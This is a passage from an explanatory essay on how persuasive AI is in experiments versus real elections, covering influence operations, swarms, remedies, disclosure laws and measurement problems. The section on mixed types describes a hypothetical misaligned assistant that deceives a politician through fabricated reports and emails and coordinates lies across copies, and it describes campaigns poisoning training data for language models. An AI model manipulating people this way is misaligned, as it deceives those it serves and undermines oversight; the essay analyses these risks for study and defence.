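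That study covers only one platform and can't exclude a small effect. But it suggests that the Agency's main problem was its audience, since most of the people who often saw its posts already agreed with them. A language model would have made the posts cheaper to write and perhaps better, but wouldn't have brought them new readers.

Investigators often describe how far an operation has spread by using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020. Its six steps are roughly these:

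1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each.
3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. News organisations outside social media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or to a call for violence.

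In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on covert operations that used its models. The first report described five, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is the simplest form of synthetic consensus, and it failed because hardly anyone saw the posts.

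Some later operations reached more readers. In February 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that had used its models to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. News sites in Latin America published them, some apparently as paid content. Paying for space is an old method, and it got the articles to readers, which the 2024 operations had been unable to do. Publication doesn't show that readers believed the articles.

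More recently, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, found hundreds of sockpuppets (fake accounts that hide who runs them) posting against export controls and arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account's one-liner about chips has ever changed anyone's mind, and such posts probably don't sway ordinary readers. But export controls depend on a small number of officials and legislators. If the accounts were meant to make a policy look unpopular to them, as the tram accounts did to the city official, we should measure their effect on those people rather than on the public. Nobody has shown that they influenced the officials either.

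The Breakout Scale has a similar limitation. It measures how far a message travels, and people can pass on a message they find ridiculous. A private conversation that changed one minister's mind would score very low until the policy changed. Low scores are still informative about operations aimed at the public, because posts can't persuade people who never see them.

### Why strong persuaders might have weak effects

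The most obvious explanation is that attention is scarce. Everyone in the experiments had agreed to read what the persuader wrote, whereas a canvasser, as Tadepalli points out, first has to get people to listen. The Spokesman-Review makes the same point about an experiment in which chatbots argued for Harris or Trump. One Trump supporter ended the chat by saying they might vote for Harris, but a campaign would first have to get such a person to talk to its chatbot.

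The need to get people's attention also affects the cost of persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with a million dollars could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, compared with 10,000 without it. The saving is useful but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a good argument, which AI has made almost free.

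Campaigns have few ways to reach people directly. Many voters no longer have a landline or open the door to strangers, and platforms control who sees a post. Texting avoids these obstacles, but it was a weak tool before AI. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes the gain in turnout from ordinary texts as small, and many recipients already meant to vote.

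Distrust makes the problem worse. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and did not know who was behind them. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, said AI was not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Yet people in the *Nature* experiments knew an AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their views. Distrust probably stops people from starting a conversation more than it protects them during one.

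The volunteers may also have been unusually easy to persuade. Tadepalli suspects that people who sign up for such a study don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The AI moved people much less on presidential candidates than on psychedelics, which gives this some support. But Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. People don't usually hold such beliefs weakly or briefly. The volunteers' willingness to keep reading may have mattered more than how firmly they held their views.

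Slow adoption is another explanation. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but had about half that many by the summer. Some firms refuse to offer AI texting, partly because voters can provoke a chatbot into saying something horrible in the candidate's name. The chatbots that campaigns use may also be much weaker than those in the experiments. According to its co-founder, the Wisconsin assistant relied only on information from the group that supported Taylor.

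Slow adoption and scarce attention both explain why AI had so little effect in 2026, but they have different implications for later elections. If campaigns have simply been slow, the effects should grow as more of them use better chatbots. If the problem is scarce attention, more chatbots could make it worse, because a voter who gets five texts a day is unlikely to welcome fifty. The reply rates fit the second explanation better, since even when campaigns did adopt AI texting, nearly everyone they contacted did not reply to the first message.

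### Influence that these tests would miss

Successful covert influence may never come to light. Suppose ten clumsy operations are failing and ten skilled ones are succeeding, and investigators catch nine of the clumsy ones and one of the skilled ones. Nine of the ten published cases would be failures, even though half of all the operations were succeeding. OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own models, so its reports would not include an operator who runs an openly available model on private machines.

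The covert accounts in the Reddit experiment went unnoticed for months, so an influence operation could succeed without being detected, and the published cases can't rule that out. But one experiment run by researchers isn't evidence that skilled hostile operations exist.

Campaigns can also use AI in ways that voters never see. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using Aaru, a company that builds groups of simulated voters, to predict how real voters would respond to an advertisement. If a campaign used the simulation to choose the best of twenty scripts and an actor read it, a count of AI advertisements would not include the result. It is unclear how well the simulations work, since most of the praise that Axios reports comes from Republicans who have used them.

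Laboratory experiments may also underestimate what AI can do. Linch points out that when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for r/ChangeMyView, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers, whereas the covert accounts on the forum itself reached the 98th. The two figures are hard to compare because one comes from paid raters and the other from forum members. Linch also says that practical and ethical limits prevent researchers from getting the most out of a model.

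AI may well be more persuasive than the experiments suggest, but that would make the gap between its effects in the laboratory and in the world wider and harder to explain. Under-elicitation, the failure to bring out everything a system can do, helps to explain the gap only if it also happens outside the laboratory, as it may have done with the Wisconsin assistant.

The influence that people ask for may be the most important omission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a voter in Los Angeles asked the chatbot Claude for help keeping the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the second round of the mayoral election. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over her rival Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, so a vote for either would have helped keep Pratt out.

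This voter brought the question herself and wanted an answer, so no campaign had to win her attention. That removes the two obstacles that stopped nearly everyone in the texting campaigns. Her conversation would not show up in advertising budgets or on the Breakout Scale. If it changed her vote, the change followed from her own goal. Many such conversations could push voters in different directions, or in the same direction if many voters put similar questions to similar models.

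People don't necessarily believe what AI tells them. In a survey reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 14 per cent considered AI more accurate about candidates than the candidates' own information, and another 14 per cent considered them equally accurate. Thirty-six per cent preferred the candidates' information, and the same share trusted neither. But someone who distrusts AI in general can still follow its advice on a race they know nothing about, especially when the advice includes links.

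Campaigns have noticed that people ask chatbots about politics. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* advises campaigns to state their candidates' positions more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and party platforms. The study also found that chatbots often cite YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice could reach voters through chatbots' answers instead of contacting each voter directly. It is still unknown how much this changes the answers or how people vote.

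### Where Tadepalli, Simon and Linch differ

All three accept that AI persuades well in experiments and has had much less visible effect outside them. They disagree about what counts as persuasion, so they interpret this gap differently.

| | Tadepalli | Simon | Linch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they are assessing | Direct argument, mainly in politics and on social media | Changing minds with reasons that people can inspect | Every kind of directed influence, including deception and relationship-building |
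| How good AI is now | Superhuman in experiments, with no visible effect outside them | Very good in conversation | In October 2026, between the median human and the median professional overall |
| What the gap shows | The experiments test persuasion under unusually easy conditions | Getting attention and changing settled views are harder than arguing well | AI's broad ability is probably lower than the experiments suggest |

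Tadepalli and Linch both give real-world evidence more weight than laboratory results, but they draw different conclusions. Tadepalli treats the two separately and says that success in the laboratory hasn't led to success outside it. Linch combines them into a single estimate of AI's ability to influence people and lowers it because real-world effects are missing, while remaining moderately uncertain. That estimate is too low if the effects are missing mainly because few campaigns have tried to produce them.

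Simon and Linch differ most over attention. Simon considers being persuasive the "easy" part, and attention one of several bottlenecks that will limit AI for the foreseeable future. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include seizing attention. By that definition, a chatbot that can't get a reply is a poor persuader in one respect, but it may get better at this, as AI has at argument. Researchers could test this by letting AI write the first text as well and seeing whether more than one or two people in a hundred answer.

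Simon's bottlenecks also apply less to an assistant that people consult every day, because it already has their attention when politics comes up. It would still have to change their existing views, which Simon considers harder than getting their attention. That difficulty would protect a loyal party voter more than someone who asks for help with a local race and has no view to change.

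## One persuader and many agents compared

An assistant that people use every day already has their attention, so it might change their views gradually without starting a debate. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

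Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

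This is good evidence against the idea that an assistant's small nudges quickly add up. However, the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The effect may have been small because people heard few of the arguments, not because they resisted them. The official in the tram example, who would be asking the assistant about trams all week, would probably hear many more.

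### The three types side by side

In the table, "measured" means someone has observed the result in real people. "Inferred" means the result follows from a definition, a simulation or a plausible mechanism, and "unknown" means there is no good evidence either way.

| | Single persuader | Swarm | Ecology of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per contact | About 13 points for one conversation (measured) | Unknown for agents that pass as people | Small changes in wording (measured), effect on opinions unknown |
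| Reach | 1–2% of people texted by campaigns (measured), far more for everyday assistants (inferred) | Large if platforms recommend the posts (inferred) | Most people who use AI or read what it writes (inferred) |
| Need for the person's attention | High, typically 14 minutes of conversation (measured) | Low, since a glance at many posts may be enough (inferred) | Low, since people meet it in ordinary reading (inferred) |
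| Persistence | About 14% of the effect after five to ten months (measured) | Unknown, though agents could renew it daily (inferred) | Unknown |
| Dependence on false identity | Low, since people who know it is an AI still change their minds (measured) | High (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Ease of attribution | Fairly easy if one company keeps the records (inferred) | Hard, since fake accounts can go unnoticed for months (measured) | Very hard, since no one directs it (inferred) |
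| What failure looks like | Few people reply (measured) | Few people see the posts (measured for simpler operations) | Slants cancel out or people ignore them (inferred) |

Most of the measured entries are in the first column. The single persuader may look strongest partly because researchers have studied it most.

### Reach multiplied by effect

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far influence could move a whole population:

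average effect = reach × effect per person reached × persistence + spread to others

The last term covers whatever the people reached pass on to everyone else. For a text campaign, the 1.7 per cent reply rate cited by Tadepalli can stand for reach, and the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured can stand for the effect. If nothing spreads, the average targeted voter moves by:

0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points

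Only 1.9 of the 12.9 points remained after five to ten months, which reduces the average to 0.03 points. Given the uncertainty in that follow-up, the lasting average effect is between about 0.01 and 0.06 points.

Even these figures are overestimates. They assume that every reply led to a full conversation, but only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied kept talking. If only those people changed their minds, the immediate average would be between 0.02 and 0.04 points. The people in the experiment were also paid volunteers, and the debaters chose topics they expected to argue well. Arguments about presidential candidates moved people by only two or three points, which would bring the average down to 0.05 or less. The formula also leaves out the other side's campaign.

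Offering to pay people doesn't necessarily get many of them to talk to a chatbot. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) offered people $1 to do so in an advertisement on Meta's social networks. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Trials like this produced the estimate, cited by Simon, that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with ordinary advertising. The comparison depends heavily on two assumptions Chen and colleagues made: that chatbots would be just as persuasive outside the survey, and that video advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of their effect. They used the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked about the advertisements, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The median guess, 14 per cent, would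 reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the cost of AI. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent of their effect, the 0.22 points mentioned above would shrink to 0.03 before any fading.

The next table shows how the average changes with other assumptions.

| Case | Reach | Points per person reached | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text campaign, immediate effect | 1.7% | 12.9 | 0.22 |
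| The same campaign after five to ten months | 1.7% | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Reply rate from the Wisconsin campaign | 0.9% | 12.9 | 0.12 |
| Persuader as good as an elite debater | 1.7% | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| Three times as many replies | 5.1% | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Swarm with an invented reach | 40% | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Tripling the number of replies triples the campaign's effect, whereas replacing the AI with a champion debater reduces it by about a third. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each of them.

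A swarm can reach people who would never answer a text, so it can match the text campaign's effect while moving each person much less. If it reached 40 per cent of the population, it would need to move each person by 0.55 points to match the campaign's immediate effect, or 0.08 points to match its lasting effect.

No field evidence shows that a swarm can do even this. In the laboratory, three opposing AI agents produced a shift equivalent to about ten points out of 100, far more than 0.55. But the shift appeared on only one of two topics, and the participants had agreed to take part in the discussion, whereas people scrolling past a forum may ignore it.

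The closest real case to a swarm is Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which had no detectable effect. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to its posts. If a swarm's posts were that concentrated and every post had an equal effect, an average shift of 0.22 points would require the most exposed one per cent of people to move by about 15 points. A swarm would therefore have to spread its posts much more evenly and make them more persuasive.

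Nobody has measured the spread term for any of the three types. Swarms may have an advantage in spread, because agents can like and repeat whatever real people pass on. But someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot is a real person who can vote, and others have good reason to take them more seriously than a fake account.

### Where an average misleads

The formula gives everyone equal weight, although some people have far more power than others. Suppose an assistant moves the tram official by 12.9 points and affects nobody else in a city of 500,000. The average movement across residents is less than 0.00003 points, but the city may still lose its tram line.

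Evidence conflicts on how easily an assistant could influence such a person. Kalla's hidden arguments had little effect over eight weeks. But the secretly manipulative advisers in Sabour's experiment steered people towards harmful options, and those people, like the official, wanted help with a decision. However, the official also has colleagues, a budget office and opponents who will complain. The danger is greatest if those people rely on the same assistant.

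Average effects are also a poor guide to the results of close votes. If a proposal leads by 5,010 votes to 4,990, it loses if 11 people switch sides, or about one voter in a thousand. The same 11 people would not change the result of a landslide. Thresholds can also magnify a small push, as when one more signature on a petition prompts everyone who was waiting for it to sign. In both cases a tiny average effect can decide the outcome, but campaign planners rarely know in advance which votes will be that close or which groups are near a threshold.

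### When the types mix

One AI can direct many others. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician's AI assistant that is a single persuader but also shapes the think-tank report and constituents' emails that seem to confirm its advice. The assistant knows the politician as well as an adviser would, and the report and emails seem to come from independent sources, as a swarm's messages would. The emails raise the subject so that the assistant doesn't have to, and the assistant can then answer doubts that the emails can't.

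If a swarm's complaints led 5 per cent of residents to ask a chatbot about the tram, and the chatbot moved them by 12.9 points, the formula gives an average shift of 0.65 points across all residents, about three times the effect of the text campaign. Both inputs are optimistic for the operator, who would also need the chatbot to argue for the operator's side.

An operator might arrange that by writing for the chatbot instead of for people. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which a campaign fills the web with text so that language models will learn from it. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human readers, so its main audience appears to be the software that collects training text. A swarm like this could fail completely on social media and still influence people through an assistant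 they trust. The websites' design is evidence of the operators' intent, but it doesn't show that any reader has changed their mind.

A different mixture arises when one model holds millions of separate conversations. In Kalla's experiment, the hidden arguments moved the whole group by an average of one percentage point, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. A text campaign that moved its repliers by 21 points would move the people it texted by an average of only 0.36:

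0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points

The weak method could have nearly three times the average effect of the strong one because it reaches everyone who uses the assistant. This comparison is uncertain, since a measured difference of one point could easily arise by chance even if the true effect were zero. But it shows why a slant in a very popular assistant can matter even if its effect on each person is small.

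People may not ask about politics often enough for such a slant to matter much. A study described by NOTUS estimated that chatbots get 650,000 political questions a week. If 100 million people used chatbots in a week and each question came from a different person, only about one user in 150 would have asked one. The 650,000 figure comes from a company that sells AI marketing and was working for a public relations firm. Both have an interest in making the subject look important.

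A widely used model also gives power to whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a contest use the same few systems, the developers could tilt the result by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. Equal access would not prevent this. Users could also mistake repetition for confirmation. For example, the official might hear the same honest opinion of the tram from four colleagues who all got it from the same assistant.

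### Remedies for a single persuader

Developers can train a model to be truthful and limit what customers use it for. A persuader trained this way should spread fewer false beliefs, but it may not be much less persuasive, because it could still make dozens of true claims that all support one side. In the contest with expert humans, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 and 0.75).

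A limit on length and speed might weaken the AI persuader more. It lost about four of its roughly 13 points when researchers made it write at a debater's pace. A platform could impose a similar limit on campaign chatbots, but nobody has tested this as a safeguard, and it would annoy people who want a quick, full answer.

Limits on use work only on operators who accept them. A company can forbid political campaigning with its own model, but an operator can retrain an openly available one instead. Retraining made a small Llama model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

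Developers also need a way to tell good influence from bad, since an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberative opinion polls as the standard. In such a poll, a cross-section of the public answers questions, studies and discusses balanced information, then answers the questions again. An assistant's influence looks better if it moves people the way deliberation did. The researchers tried this with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals. The standard is attractive because developers don't have to decide which policies are right. However, an assistant could move people in the approved direction by flattering or misleading them, so developers need to check its methods separately.

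An AI that is already lying on purpose is a harder problem. *Powerful misaligned AIs* suggests having rival AIs expose one another's lies, publicising tests that catch a model lying, and avoiding large shared memories through which copies of an AI across a government could coordinate. It says truthfulness training probably would not help much by then, because the lying would have survived earlier safety training. Avoiding a shared memory seems the most practical of these ideas, because a government could do it without knowing whether its AI is honest, but it would make the AI less useful to departments that need to work together.

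### Remedies for swarms and ecologies

A swarm depends on false identities and hidden coordination, so its opponents can act against it without judging whether its posts are true. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be independent, with outside audits of the results. This method can wrongly flag real residents who all post on the same evening because they have just heard about a tram line. It can also miss a good swarm that has learned to imitate them.

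Identity checks would make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts. But millions of people online have no official identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and thieves can take over verified accounts. A dissident may be safe only while anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour systems that periodically confirm that an account belongs to a person without revealing which one. Even a perfect system wouldn't stop "cyborg" campaigns, in which real people post machine-written text.

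Platforms may not want to search thoroughly for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues suggest excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes.

When the influence comes from many interacting agents, there are no false accounts to remove. Using models with different training data would help if it made their biases more independent, but buying from several companies doesn't guarantee that. An organisation could test for independence by asking each model the same questions and checking whether they err in the same direction. However, one of the models is probably the most accurate, and replacing it with a worse one for the sake of diversity adds errors of another kind.

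Incentives may matter more than the variety of models, because different models will still drift towards the same messages if software keeps copying whatever gets the most replies. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms ignore fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. They intend this as a measure against swarms, but it would also weaken the selection that pushes many agents in one direction. It wouldn't help where the replies come from real people.

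### Labels and laws

The best evidence on labels comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. They randomly assigned each participant to see one of three notices beside the same chatbot.

| Notice | Change of attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
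| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label made no meaningful difference, although nearly everyone remembered seeing it. People learned little from it, since 98 to 99 per cent of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that an older model was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

People who saw the chatbot's aim argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. In the formula above, halving the effect would reduce the text campaign's average from 0.22 to 0.11 points. Reach might fall too, because real voters could leave as soon as they read the notice, whereas the participants had to stay for at least two rounds.

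Participants learned from the notice that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, so some may have been reacting to the concealment. A notice might reduce a campaign's influence less if the campaign had nothing to hide. The effect could also wear off once people see such notices every day. It also depends on the operator disclosing the aim truthfully, but a swarm's operator would lie about it, and an ecology has no aim to disclose.

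European law mostly requires the weaker kind of notice. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. This could matter much more for a swarm than for a chatbot, because a thousand agents labelled as AI could no longer pass for a thousand neighbours. But anyone running a covert swarm already intends to deceive people and is unlikely to label it.

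A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think this is a better model for persuasive chatbots, which the regulation does not cover. Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It could apply to an adviser that tricks people out of their savings. It probably would not cover a one-sided but accurate chatbot, and it would be hard to show significant harm from a slightly changed opinion about trams.

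American rules are narrower. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that a voter is talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voice calls illegal after automated calls imitated President Biden's voice in 2024. Both rules regulate who or what is speaking, but not the speaker's aim.

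AI companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Whether these frameworks cover persuasion has varied between companies and over time. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion, relying mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive its messages seemed. Chen and colleagues object that such judgements rarely match how much messages change people's minds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks and chose to handle it through rules on how customers may use its models. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework for models that could manipulate people at a large scale in high-stakes situations.

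Such tests can help with a single persuader, because the developer can examine the model before releasing it. They are less useful against a swarm, which could run on many copies of a model no more persuasive than an ordinary person. An ecology is even harder to test in advance, since its models come from different companies and the slant may appear only after they start reading one another's posts.

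## Why the effect is hard to measure

Testing a model before release shows how it affects the volunteers who talk to it. To learn how it affects a society, researchers need to know what the same people would have believed without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose the city official shelves the tram line a week after consulting the assistant. The assistant may have changed the official's mind, or a budget cut announced that morning may have done it. Researchers can't rerun the week without the assistant to find out.

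Simple comparisons don't reliably isolate the AI's effect. Comparing the official's views before and after using the assistant would wrongly attribute the budget cut's effect to the assistant. Officials who ask an assistant about trams may already have more doubts than those who don't, so comparing the two groups could also mislead. The polls before the 2026 midterms had the same weakness, since much besides AI advertising could have moved the result. Random assignment makes it possible to measure the average effect, but not to identify which officials changed their minds because of the AI.

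Researchers also have to decide what people would have seen without AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the net impact of AI persuasion depends on what it displaces. If a chat with an AI moves someone by five points, but they would otherwise have read a leaflet that moved them by three, the AI has added only two. An experiment whose control group chats about a neutral topic would measure the full five points.

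### Volunteers and what they report

People who finish an experiment may differ from those who don't. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested persuasion in spoken conversations with AI. Of the 1,082 people who accepted the invitation, only 616 were included in the analysis. The researchers think most dropouts had technical problems. But if many of them disliked talking to a machine, the results describe people who don't mind it.

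Dropout distorts results more when one group loses more people than another, because the groups are then no longer alike. In two of the experiments with expert persuaders, people paired with a human dropped out more often than people paired with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

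The choice of topics can also inflate an average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 policy issues on which an earlier experiment had found relatively strong persuasion. This suited a test of whether a label weakens persuasion, but their 12.6-point effect is probably larger than the average across all political issues.

Volunteers may also give the answers they think the researchers want. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the consent form said participants might talk with an AI. They then rated their attitude, had the conversation and immediately answered the same questions again, so the purpose was fairly easy to guess. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, 73 per cent of participants thought one aim of the study was to understand effects on political attitudes.

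Experimenter demand, in which participants answer as they think the researcher wants, seems to be a modest problem. De Quidt (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pressed participants to answer in a particular way to see how far this could distort results. Across 11 standard tasks, the estimated limits on the distortion averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In tests on more than 12,000 people reported in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, telling participants the purpose of a study did not alter the treatment effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude in a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that the likely impact is limited.

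Even so, a modest distortion can matter when the measured effect is small. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a distortion of 0.13 standard deviations is about three points. That is too small to explain the AI's 13-point effect on policy attitudes, but it is as large as chatbots' effect on support for presidential candidates.

People's reports of their own behaviour are no more reliable than their reports of their opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* checked official records and found that 28 per cent of participants had claimed to vote but had not. The treatment's effects were nearly the same among these people as among those who had answered truthfully. The false answers therefore did not create the result, though they would make an estimate of turnout based on self-reports unreliable.

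Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political actions also found that effects on attitudes are a poor guide to effects on behaviour. They counted a petition as signed only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. Across 15 versions of the treatment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. In a second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Giving information about the issue raised signatures by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight, while a combination of all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

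These correlations rest on only 15 and eight data points, so they are very imprecise and could have missed a moderately strong link. A weak link is plausible, though, because attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI could therefore persuade many existing opponents of the tram to sign a petition against it, and a survey of attitudes would show little change.

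Most experiments also measure attitudes only once, straight after the conversation. This overstates the lasting effect of one conversation, as the ten-month follow-up of the expert contest showed, but it may understate the combined effect of many. To test whether influence accumulates, researchers have to compare people who had two conversations with people who had one. This is expensive because if the second conversation adds half as much as the first, detecting its effect takes four times as many people as detecting the effect of the first.

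### Outdated models and forbidden experiments

By the time an experiment is published, the models it tested may be out of date. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested what were then the most advanced models from four companies. Newer ones appeared so soon that the team ran a second experiment in November, and the paper came out the following March. Reviews are even further behind because they combine older experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, found too little evidence to say whether models or humans were more persuasive. By then, the first contests between newer models and expert humans were already under way.

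Linch finds it hard to say how persuasive AI was even three months ago. Newer models may not be more persuasive in every respect, but researchers can't assume that old results still hold. People change too, and someone who has used chatbots for years may respond differently from someone trying one for the first time.

Researchers cannot ethically test a swarm of AI agents on real voters, and when they study deception they tend to keep the stakes small and tell participants the truth afterwards. The covert Reddit experiment avoided some of these limits by running without users' consent, but the resulting outcry makes a repeat unlikely.

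Asking for consent can also change the result. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 46 per cent, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice about the chatbot's aim had a similar effect. This is consistent with the finding that people rarely adjust their answers to suit researchers, because knowing what a study is for is different from knowing that the chatbot is trying to change your mind. Studies of fully informed volunteers therefore measure how AI affects people who have been warned, but a dishonest campaign won't warn its targets.

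Other researchers can't check most of the conversations from the contest with experts, because Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 examples. The others often contain personal details, and a record of what was said and how much it influenced each listener could be used to train a more persuasive model.

### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require very large experiments. Suppose that about half of voters support the tram and researchers want to detect a change of *d* in that share. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

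*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The two halves are the shares of supporters and opponents. Their product measures how much individual votes vary, and the 2 accounts for chance variation in both groups. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of experiments in which the AI has no effect. Adding 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*.

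For a difference of one percentage point, *d* is 0.01 and *n* is about 39,000. For a difference of 0.2 points, *n* is nearly a million. The formula squares *d*, so an effect one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many people.

Sometimes researchers have to assign whole communities instead of individuals. Votes are secret, for example, and officials publish only the totals for each area. People in one community tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. If *m* is the number of people in each community and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers, the required sample grows by a factor of:

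1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With communities of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11.

| Difference to detect | People per group, individual assignment | People per group, community assignment | Communities per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 17,000 | 17 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 430,000 | 430 |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 | 10.8 million | 10,800 |

At this correlation, a community of 1,000 people provides as much information as 91 unrelated people, and a city of a million provides no more than 100 would. Making a community larger therefore hardly helps, so researchers need to study more communities.

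In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in 2020. Over eight months, the average person in the treatment group received 754 advertisements. Measured from voting records, the campaign's effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.12. An experiment this precise can reliably detect only changes of about a third of a point or more. The records also don't show whom people voted for, so even with two million people the researchers could not tell whether anyone had switched candidates.

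Aggarwal and colleagues designed their experiment partly to answer a pollster's complaint that earlier experiments, by testing a single advertisement, were like feeding someone one potato chip and then checking their health. They think field experiments may understate the effect of advertising for this reason, while survey experiments may overstate it because participants have to pay attention.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, measured the effect of advertisements on votes by randomly assigning 210 Florida postcode areas to receive Democratic advertisements or none. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85. Adjusting for earlier election results more than halved the standard error, but the experiment still had only a 21 per cent chance of detecting a one-point effect. Combining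 this result with three earlier experiments, none of them conclusive alone, gave a best estimate of a 0.7-point gain, give or take about 0.4. Pooling experiments is therefore one of the few affordable ways to measure effects this small.

### When the control group is exposed too

The sample-size formula assumes that the treatment doesn't reach the control group. In a network it often does, because people talk to each other and read each other's posts. Statisticians call this interference. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023) explains that, with interference, a person's outcome depends on everyone's treatment, not just their own.

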